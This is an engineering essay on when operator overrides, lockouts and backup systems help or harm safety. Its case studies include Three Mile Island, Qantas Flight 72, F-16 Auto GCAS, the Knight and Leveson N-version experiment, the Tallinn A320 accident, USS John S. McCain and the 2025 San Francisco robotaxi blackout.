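The operators thought the cooling system had too much water. They watched the level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the system's pressure, and they had been trained not to let the system fill completely. The open valve was at the top of that tank, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing water. An indicator light showed that the control room had sent the valve a signal to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the printer that recorded them fell more than two hours behind.

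The commission put much of the blame on training, written procedures and the design of the control room. In the formula, w was high partly because of how others had equipped and prepared the operators.

In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, and operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps. The incident had no serious consequences because the reactor was at only 9% power and someone closed a second valve in the leaking line about 20 minutes later. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote that the same event at full power could well have damaged the fuel. He or a colleague asked for clear instructions to operators 13 months before Three Mile Island, but none were issued.

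Regulators had also made a mistake in their reasoning. Roger Mattson, a senior official at the NRC, told the commission that people had thought of the operator as "a force for good", so a safety analysis that ignored him seemed cautious. Such an analysis is cautious in setting r to zero, but not in also setting w to zero.

None of this supports locking operators out altogether. Closing the second valve was the operators' job, and it would have stopped the leak at Three Mile Island, as it did at Davis-Besse. The operators needed to be able to close that valve, but they did not need unrestricted power to turn down the emergency cooling.

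### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to send false readings. The autopilot disconnected and the captain flew by hand. Two minutes after the false readings began, the flight control computers pushed the nose down, because the readings showed the wing meeting the air at a dangerously steep angle. The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick. The aircraft did not respond for about two seconds, and it dropped about 150 feet. It then responded normally, but less than three minutes later the computers pushed the nose down again, less violently.

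At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau [ATSB], 2011) traced the accident to a gap in the software. The computers compared the angle readings from all three units. If one of the two they normally used disagreed with the others, they ignored it and held an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This worked very well against a single false spike but failed when one unit sent several spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

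The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. It classed the effect as hazardous, one level below catastrophic, and found that the software had stayed within the permitted probability of 10⁻⁷ per hour. One event in 28 million hours is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. But with only one event, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the software may have exceeded the limit.

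Flight 72 shows that an automatic protection can cause an accident when its data are false and the pilot cannot immediately stop it, but it is weaker evidence that an override would have prevented the injuries. The computers' command lasted less than two seconds and threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. A pilot with full authority would still have needed part of that time to notice and react. Fastened seat belts would have prevented more injuries, since at least 60 passengers were seated with theirs undone.

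Better handling of false data also helped more than an override could. Airbus first gave crews a procedure to follow in the minutes after an air data unit went wrong, when they had time to act, and then redesigned the software.

### Limits on Airbus and Boeing aircraft

The protection that misfired on Flight 72 is one of a set of limits that Airbus has used since the A320. The pilot cannot exceed these limits while the sensors and computers are working properly. With the flaps up, for example, the computers do not allow more than 2.5 g or 67 degrees of bank, however far the pilot moves the sidestick. They also keep the wing below the angle at which it stalls.

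Boeing's limits on the 777 and 787 are softer, and a pilot can exceed them by applying enough force. The control wheel pushes back if the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, and the column becomes heavier to pull as the aircraft nears a stall.

Airbus enforces fixed limits so that pilots can react quickly. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back and get close to the best climb the aircraft can manage, without having to judge how near it is to stalling or breaking. Boeing lets pilots override its limits because designers cannot foresee every emergency. Regulations require an airliner's structure to survive 1.5 times its limit load, which for a limit of 2.5 g is 3.75 g. A pilot about to hit the ground might sensibly use some of that margin and accept permanent damage to the aircraft.

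Supporters of Boeing's approach often cite a China Airlines 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew recovered by pulling about 5 g, which badly damaged the aircraft, and landed in San Francisco with everyone alive. A hard limit of 2.5 g might have prevented that recovery, but hard limits on bank and pitch might also have prevented the dive, so the case supports both designs.

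Other well-known accidents are also hard to use as evidence. In 2009 an Air France A330 stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing 228 people, but ice had blocked its speed sensors and the computers had already dropped the limit that prevents a stall. The accident shows how much a hard limit depends on good data, but it is weak evidence about whether the limit is a good idea when the data are sound. Boeing departed from its own principle on the 737 MAX, where MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots pulled back.

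Comparing the two makers' accident rates does not show which type of limit is safer either, because their aircraft also differ in age, routes, airlines and pilot training. Even if the aircraft differed only in the type of limit, the comparison would need far too many flights. Suppose that fatal accidents that depend on the type of limit happen once in 100 million flights with one design and half as often with the better one. Researchers would need about 4.6 billion flights with each design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the world's airlines make roughly 40 million flights a year.

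Accident records also leave out the cases where a limit or an override prevented an accident. If an Airbus limit stops a startled pilot from stalling the aircraft, or a Boeing pilot pushes past 35 degrees of bank to miss another aircraft, the flight lands and nobody investigates. Airlines already collect flight data that could show how often pilots reach each limit, whether the sensors were right at the time, and what the pilot was trying to do. Designers would learn more from a few thousand such events than from the handful of crashes.

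### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Fighter pilots fly low, can lose track of which way is up, and sometimes black out in hard turns. On its *Auto GCAS* page, Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from the pilot to prevent these crashes.

The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path is about to meet the ground, it prompts the pilot to pull up. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at 5 g and returns control once the path is clear. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, lists the Air Force's three requirements in order of priority: the system must do no harm, must not interfere with the pilot's work, and must prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last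 because pilots fly low on purpose, and a system that kept interrupting them would be irritating and dangerous.

Good timing removes most of the conflict between pilot and machine. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an account on an F-16 enthusiasts' website of flight tests in 1998, reports that pilots typically pulled up about 1.5 seconds before they would have hit the ground. If the system waits until a pilot who could see the danger would already have acted, it will seldom overrule a competent pilot. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) formalises this idea by counting an activation as nuisance-free only if at least one control input has to reach its maximum before the aircraft's closest approach to the ground, because the system could have waited longer if a gentler manoeuvre would have been enough.

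Waiting that long leaves no room for a pilot's mistake. The 1998 team at first let pilots override the system at any time, because pilots insisted on final authority. The team then found that an override in the wrong direction for 0.3 seconds could lose hundreds of feet of altitude. In one demonstration the aircraft was descending at about 900 feet per second, or about 270 feet in 0.3 seconds.

The team therefore locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during the recovery. He could still pull harder, up to the aircraft's limits, which could only help. He could also switch the system off by using a paddle at the base of the stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. Lockheed Martin says the version now in service also has a pilot override.

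This compromise lets the pilot reject the whole recovery, but a confused or half-conscious pilot cannot spoil it by pulling the stick the wrong way. For an unconscious pilot, r is zero, and any movement of his hand can only do harm.

In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those tests were typical of real emergencies, its probability of failure is below about one in 560, with 95% confidence. Since entering service in late 2014, it has saved 12 aircraft and 13 pilots by Lockheed Martin's count. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both counts are a few years old. A member of an Air Force test squadron, quoted by DefenceTalk, said the service had 34 such F-16 crashes between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people.

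Each save is fairly convincing by itself. One instructor watched his unconscious student's aircraft pull out of a dive, and recordings from the cockpit display later confirmed that the system had done it. But a count of saves leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent, needless activations, and the times pilots switched it off. Supporting the laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes would require those figures and the hours flown. The saves show that the automatic recovery is valuable, but not how much the off switch helps or harms.

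Air forces evidently trust the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS). The US Navy is about to begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, as Aviation Week reported in *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026). Taiwan has asked for faster installation since one of its older F-16s disappeared at night on 6 January 2026. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that the pilot had described a computer fault that left him unable to see his flight path or altitude. A pilot in that position badly needs an automatic recovery, but Auto-GCAS could have helped him only if the fault had left the system's own data intact.

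### Ways to limit an override

Most restrictions on an override prevent some rescues along with the mistakes. Suppose a restriction cuts mistaken overrides from one in 10,000 demands to one in 100,000, but also cuts the share of controller failures that operators rescue from 70% to 50%. With the earlier figure for h, the restriction prevents nine harmful mistakes per million demands, but operators no longer rescue a fifth of all controller failures. It therefore reduces harm overall only if the controller fails less than about 4.5 times in 100,000 demands. The same restriction can make a mature machine safer but a new one, whose controller fails more often, more dangerous.

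A timed lockout, such as Sizewell B's 30-minute rule, stops operators from reversing a shutdown before they have had time to understand it. Suppose 90% of mistaken interventions but only 5% of necessary ones would come in the first half-hour. A lockout for that period would lower the break-even failure rate, above which an override does more good than harm, from 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

The calculation assumes that operators who have to wait will then choose correctly. At Three Mile Island, the operators misunderstood the plant for more than two hours, so a half-hour lockout might only have postponed the mistake. A better rule adds a physical condition to the time limit. In April 1979, the NRC told owners of similar reactors to leave the emergency pumps on for at least 20 minutes, then turn them down only if the cooling water was at least 50°F below its boiling point or the low-pressure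 pumps had taken over. This was a written procedure, but engineers can build the same test into the controls.

Technicians often have to bypass a protection system to repair or test it, and they may forget to switch it back on. A bypass that expires automatically limits this risk. Suppose a system has an average probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³, and somebody leaves it bypassed for one extra day a year. That day adds 1/365 to the average, raising it to about 3.7 × 10⁻³. If the bypass ends automatically after eight hours, the average is about 1.9 × 10⁻³.

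A bypass that expires during a repair can shut the plant down unnecessarily. Designers can reduce this risk with a warning before it expires and a way to renew it deliberately. A permanent display in the control room matters as much as the timer, because the next shift needs to know that the protection is off.

**Two-person actions.** If each of two people would wrongly approve an action one time in 100, and they judge independently, both will approve it one time in 10,000. But suppose the second person simply goes along with the first in 10% of cases. The figure becomes:

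0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³

That is 11 times worse. People who look at the same misleading display may agree much more often than that. At Three Mile Island, it took a long time for anyone to recognise the damage to the core, even after supervisors took charge. A second person protects well against a slip, such as turning the wrong switch, but much less well against a shared misunderstanding. The rule also fails if only one person is there.

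A spacecraft may have only one person free to act, so NASA's *HR-34*, guidance for software engineers, calls for two steps instead of two people. The software first prompts the operator to confirm a critical command, then checks that the spacecraft is in a suitable state for it. One command can switch off the main control channel if a spare is available, but switching off the spare takes two separate commands. NASA also recommends that the software reject unsafe commands. This protects against slips, but if the software's criteria for what is safe are wrong, it removes the override exactly when the crew needs it.

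**Making the stop lead only to a safe state** reduces h but leaves w unchanged. Passengers on a driverless train may press the stop button by mistake as often as before, but few of those mistakes hurt anybody if the train stops at a suitable place and staff control the restart. If h falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the break-even failure rate drops to 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, and the button is worth having even on an extremely reliable controller.

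Designers have to be right about what a system needs to stay safe after it is stopped. At Three Mile Island, the fuel kept producing heat after the reactor shut down, and that heat damaged the core. An emergency stop at such a reactor must halt the nuclear reaction but leave the cooling running.

A designer can also limit the controller without reducing the operator's powers. Suppose a valve starts closed and becomes dangerous when it is 60% open. If the controller can open it by 10% a second, the operator has six seconds to respond to a faulty command. A cap of 1% a second gives the operator a minute, which raises r without extra training.

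A cap on the controller's strength is a disadvantage when full strength is needed. If Airbus had limited how sharply the A330's computers could lower the nose, the passengers on Qantas Flight 72 might have suffered only bruises, but the same limit could have weakened the protection in a real stall. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system would be nearly useless if it could only pull up gently.

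### Choosing between the techniques

| Technique | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Timed lockout | Wrong interventions come early and necessary ones come late | Operators are still confused when the lockout ends |
| Expiring bypass | Logs show bypasses left on after the work was finished | Repairs often outlast the timer |
| Two-person action | Most mistakes are one person's slips | Both people rely on the same faulty display, or have no time to confer |
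| Stop to a safe state | Trials show that the machine can stop safely wherever it is used | Stopping is itself dangerous, as in flight |
| Cap on commands | Dangerous faults involve larger or faster commands than normal work | Real emergencies need the controller's full power |

Owners could collect most of this evidence by recording every override, including the harmless ones. Engineers would then replay the data from each one in a simulator to find out what the controller would have done without the override. The break-even formula compares the rate of rescues with the rate of harmful mistakes, so an owner who can count both does not need a separate estimate of the controller's failure rate.

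A few incidents can be enough to judge whether an override helps. Suppose a fleet's records contain eight rescues and one harmful mistake, all of similar severity. If the override did as much harm as good, a result at least that favourable would occur only about 2% of the time. Five rescues and four harmful mistakes would leave the question open, and the owner might try restricting the override on part of the fleet.

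Harmless mistakes deserve as much study as harmful ones, because luck may be the only reason they were harmless. Operators at Davis-Besse interfered with emergency cooling when the reactor was at 9% power, and a simulator could have shown what the same action would do at full power. The simulator used to train Three Mile Island's operators had not been programmed to reproduce the conditions they later faced in the accident.

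## Whether backups work when they are needed

A backup prevents an accident only if it works when the main system fails, and many backups sit unused for years before that happens. In that time a backup may break without anyone noticing. A backup in good order may still fail for the same reason as the main system, or the operator may realise too late that it is needed. How much safety a designer loses by removing a backup depends on how often these things happen.

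### Hidden faults

A backup, like the safety valve in the earlier example, can break without anyone noticing until the next test. The average fraction of time it is unavailable is roughly λ × T / 2, where λ is its rate of hidden faults and T is the number of hours between tests. With one hidden fault per 100,000 hours, a backup is unavailable on average 4.4% of the time if technicians test it yearly and 0.4% if they test it monthly. With yearly tests, the chance of a hidden fault rises from close to zero just after a test to about 8% just before the next one.

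The formula assumes that the test would find any fault. Starting an emergency generator every month, for example, shows that the engine runs, but not that it can power a hospital for six hours. Suppose a monthly test covers 90% of a backup's possible faults, and nobody checks for the rest during its 20-year life. The faults the test covers make the backup unavailable about 0.3% of the time, and the others add about 8%. Testing weekly instead of monthly would barely help. Adding one complete test a year would reduce the total to about 0.8%.

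Tests can also take a backup out of service. If each test lasts τ hours, the average unavailability becomes:

λ × T / 2 + τ / T

This is lowest when T = √(2τ/λ). For a two-hour test and the same fault rate, the best interval is about 26 days, giving an unavailability of about 0.6%. Daily tests would raise it to about 8%, because the backup would spend two hours of every day under test. If technicians forget to reconnect the backup after one test in 1,000, and nobody notices until the next test, that adds another 0.1 percentage points whatever the interval.

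### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Testing a backup by itself cannot show whether it would fail together with the main system. Engineers can reasonably expect two pumps to wear out at different times, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns against assuming that design faults in software will also cause failures at different times.

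*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority, relies on this assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million simulated cases.

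Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed.

Some pairs were much worse than the average. Over the million cases, one program from Virginia failed 323 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. But the Californian program failed in all 323 cases where the Virginian program failed, so it would have been useless as a backup for that program.

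The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the calculations had limited precision. Others forgot one of the two angles at which three points lie in a straight line, 0° and 180°. The programmers had misunderstood the same difficult parts of the problem, and the specification had not misled them.

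Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading supporter of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected. They considered the student programmers' methods too casual and 200 acceptance tests too few, and argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, only two of the 82 faults removed before acceptance were identical.

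*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that counting identical faults does not test whether failures are independent, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. It also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs and 921,000 cases, which used development methods closer to those the critics recommended and whose results also contradicted independence. The critics had a fair point that small student programs may not represent industrial software, but they had no measurements showing that better methods would make failures independent.

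Voting still helped in both experiments. In Knight and Leveson's, a single program failed on an average of about 700 cases in a million, while a majority of three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, that number would have been between one and two. In NASA's experiment, a single program failed on about 6,000 cases in a million and a majority of three on about 200, roughly twice as many as if the failures had been independent. A second or third version can therefore be well worth having, but a designer cannot work out its value from the programs' individual failure rates alone.

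Language models have since made extra versions much cheaper, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of the same specification. But models trained on similar data may repeat each other's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Answering questions is very different from controlling a machine, but the result matters for any system that votes, because two models with the same wrong answer can outvote a third that is right.

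### The A320 accident at Tallinn

The Airbus A320 has four computers that can move the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose. The two primary computers use different hardware and software from the two standby ones. If all four lose control of the elevators, the pilots can still tilt the whole tailplane by turning a mechanically linked trim wheel beside the thrust levers.

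On 28 February 2018, SmartLynx Airlines Estonia was training four students at Tallinn in an A320 with seven people on board. The students practised landing and taking off again without stopping. After each touchdown, the computers began to return the tailplane to zero, and the instructor held the trim wheel to keep the tailplane at the right setting for take-off. A mechanism in the tail should have signalled to the computers that a pilot had taken over, but it worked only intermittently. When it failed, the computer in charge detected that the tailplane was not following its commands and stopped controlling the aircraft's pitch.

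According to the Estonian Safety Investigation Bureau's *Accident, Loss of Control with Airbus A320-214 near Tallinn Airport on 28.02.2018* (2019), the crew reset the primary computers nine times that day, as their manual allowed. They did not reset one of them after a further fault, probably because they had not noticed the fault. Shortly after 15:05, as the aircraft rolled along the runway, the other primary computer also stopped controlling pitch, and a standby computer took over.

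A few seconds earlier, the left landing gear had bounced for about one second. Each standby computer has two channels that check each other but are not exactly synchronized. Only one channel timed the bounce as just long enough to mean that the aircraft was flying, so the two channels issued different elevator commands and the computer stopped controlling the elevators. The second standby computer had received the same landing-gear data and failed in the same way almost immediately.

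The elevators locked in their neutral position, and a red message appeared with the instruction to use manual trim only. The student and then the instructor pulled back on their sidesticks, which no longer had any effect on pitch. The aircraft rose to 48 feet and sank again, and its engines hit the runway about 18 seconds after the message.

The aircraft then climbed steeply. The safety pilot read the message aloud, and the instructor began to use the trim wheel 36 seconds after the message had first appeared. The aircraft reached 1,590 feet and dived to about 600 feet before the instructor steadied it with the wheel and engine thrust. Both damaged engines failed as he flew back, and the aircraft landed 150 metres short of the runway. Two people had minor injuries, and the aircraft was beyond repair.

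The mechanical backup probably saved everyone on board, but the instructor started using it too late to prevent the first impact. Crews had no training for this failure during take-off because it was considered so unlikely. The backup also needed hydraulic pressure as well as a cable, because the trim wheel controls hydraulic motors. Pumps on the engines normally supply that pressure. After both engines failed, the airflow turning one of them may have supplied just enough for limited control.

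Maintenance rules for the A320 did not require testing the mechanism that signals when a pilot takes over. Investigators found that its oil was almost twice as viscous as it should have been, but could not confirm that this caused the fault. The aircraft's safety analysis had not considered a failure of that mechanism while a pilot was holding the wheel. Investigators had this combination checked, and it still met the numerical target. The analysis also left out the standby computers' reaction to the bounce, because they were working as designed and their reaction did not count as a failure.

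Airbus has since forbidden crews to reset a primary computer in flight after this type of fault, and has begun work on software changes for both types of computer. The Bureau also recommended that Airbus add maintenance procedures for the mechanism. These measures reduce the chance that pilots will need the trim wheel but do not make pilots quicker to use it.

### Electrical backup on later Airbus aircraft

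In the A380 and A350, Airbus replaced the mechanical backup used in its earlier aircraft with a separate electrical one. This backup has its own simple controller, sensors and power supply. If the main flight computers fail, it carries commands from the sidestick and pedals to some of the control surfaces.

This saves the weight of long cables and the work of keeping them adjusted, and it lets pilots keep using their normal controls. At Tallinn, the instructor had to realise that his sidestick was useless and then fly with a wheel that pilots seldom use for this purpose. An electrical backup that took over automatically could have spared him both problems if its designers had included loss of elevator control among the failures that activate it. The computers at Tallinn had not failed completely, since they still had power and the sidesticks could still control roll.

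An electrical backup depends on electricity, as the main system does. A software error or a lightning strike that damages electronics cannot disable a mechanical cable. Designers who use an electrical backup therefore have to show that its wiring, power supply and components are separate enough from the main system's, as they do when they remove the steering shaft from a car. Replacing the cable may still be worthwhile on an aircraft whose mechanical backup already needs hydraulic pressure, because the cable was never a completely independent way to fly.

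### The collision of USS *John S. McCain*

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* near Singapore. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both steering and speed, so he ordered the crew to transfer throttle control to the next station. The crew accidentally transferred steering control as well. The helmsman found that his wheel had no effect and reported a loss of steering, although the steering equipment was working.

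The ship's steering was in a backup manual mode, which allowed one station to take control without the other's agreement. When control was transferred, the rudder returned to center and the ship began turning left, towards the tanker. The crew then tried to slow the ship with touchscreen throttles. The controls for the two propellers were no longer linked, so at first only the left propeller slowed, which tightened the turn. The ships collided about three minutes after the accidental transfer, and ten sailors died.

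The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the touchscreens deprived the crew of the feel of a physical lever, which would have made the mismatch between the throttles easier to notice. It mainly blamed the Navy's poor oversight, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. In August 2019, the Navy announced that it would put physical throttles back on destroyers with this bridge system, after crews strongly preferred them in a survey.

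A physical throttle lets a sailor immediately see or feel that two settings don't match, but it still sends its commands to the engines electronically, so the Navy made an existing control easier to use without adding an independent backup. Physical throttles also would not have shown the helmsman which station controlled the steering. He needed a clear display of who was in control and a quick way to take control back.

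### Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation created a backlog, and some cars waited where they had stopped.

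Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that it detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon and had few problems for several hours. Requests began to far exceed the usual number at about 5 pm, and the company suspended service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help.

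Waymo points out that not all of these stops were at dark signals, since some resulted from congestion or other drivers' behaviour. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. But a stop that clears itself can still block an ambulance while it lasts. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that cars had to be manually retrieved at least 63 times, and that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. (Its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to count stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.)

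The telephone line for emergency crews was another backup that failed under load. The city made 31 calls to it, and one caller waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Emergency workers drove at least two Waymo cars out of the way, which they could do because the cars still had steering wheels and pedals.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it began operating, and they had worked in smaller blackouts. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies self-driving car safety, described the stoppage as a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. The cars were following a cautious rule, but Waymo had not ensured that it could answer all the requests the rule might generate.

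Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more information and reduces how often they ask for help. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to vehicles or when it would increase its capacity to respond.

Other fleets have stopped for different reasons. In June 2022, nearly 60 of Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco stopped after they lost contact with a company server, according to internal messages that Wired reported. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, which police preliminarily blamed on a system malfunction. Extra remote staff might have shortened the delays in the San Francisco blackout, but remote staff cannot help a car that has lost its connection to them.

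### Remote staff as a shared resource

Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles and 20 remote operators. If each vehicle needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others, about ten will need help at any moment. Twenty operators would be enough about 99.8% of the time, so remote help would look like a very reliable backup.

A blackout makes many vehicles ask at once. If all 1,000 need three minutes each, clearing them takes:

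1,000 × 3 / 20 = 150 minutes

The average vehicle waits about 75 minutes. To clear them all in ten minutes, the company would need 300 operators, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. The calculation also assumes that every vehicle requests help only once and that operators can deal with them in any order. As Stanford CIS points out, some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff may have to move particular cars first.

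Reducing the number of requests is usually cheaper. If better information lets 90% of the vehicles continue without help, the same 20 operators can deal with the remaining 100 in 15 minutes. Waymo hopes to reduce requests by marking blackout areas. But a car that no longer requests confirmation may cross a junction when it should have waited, so the company also has to check how well its cars handle unlit traffic signals without help.

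An emergency that leaves robotaxis needing remote help may also cut their link to remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco blackout also disrupted mobile networks, and warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis blocking the streets. The cars therefore need some way to get out of traffic without outside help.

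### When a backup makes things worse

People who want to remove backups can argue that an untested backup costs money, adds parts that can fail, and gives owners false confidence. Knight and Leveson note that even hardware redundancy can make a system less reliable overall by adding components. The Tallinn accident partly supports this argument, because the first fault was in the mechanism that lets pilots override the computers. The trim wheel that helped the crew land had earlier caused the primary computers to give up control.

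A backup, like an override, makes a system safer only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose the main system fails once in a million hours and a neglected backup fails 4.4% of the times it is needed. The backup still makes the system safer unless it causes almost one equally serious failure per million hours. If the main system fails only once in a billion hours, the backup must cause fewer than about one such failure per billion hours. Proving the backup harmless would then be as hard as proving the main system reliable.

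This is a good argument against leaving a backup unmaintained, but not necessarily for removing it. Regular tests would make the backup more dependable, and isolating it from the main system would make it less likely to cause failures. Removal makes more sense when those improvements cost more than they are worth, or when another backup can do the same job with fewer connections to the main system.

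### Records that could settle the matter

Owners already test many backups, but a record of only "passed" can leave out whether the backup worked on the first attempt, before technicians cleaned or adjusted anything. Technicians should record this, along with which functions they tested and the time since the last test. If yearly tests find a hidden fault in 4% of backups, backups are unavailable about 2% of the time on average. Fleets can collect this evidence quickly. Testing a thousand aircraft once a year would produce 3,000 results in three years. If none found a fault, the owner could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one backup in 1,000 would fail its next test.

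Even perfect test results would not show that the backup works in the conditions that disable the main system. Owners also need records of every real demand on the backup, including what caused it, how long the operator took to start using the backup, and whether it worked. They need to record cases in which the backup disturbed a working main system too, because ordinary tests seldom measure how often that happens.

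Engineers could apply Knight and Leveson's method to two learned controllers by running both on the same recorded journeys and counting the cases where both fail. Suppose the main controller fails on 1,000 cases. If the backup fails on 300 of them, its probability of failure on demand is 30% for these cases, even if it fails on only one case in 1,000 overall. The designer should then look for a backup that works differently rather than add a third controller trained on the same data.

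A robotaxi company could test its remote staff with a drill in which hundreds of simulated cars send requests for help within a few minutes, with some cars blocking others, and publish the longest waits as well as the average. If the last car waited two hours, a regulator could refuse to count remote help as a backup in a citywide emergency and limit the size of the fleet until the cars could get off the road without help.
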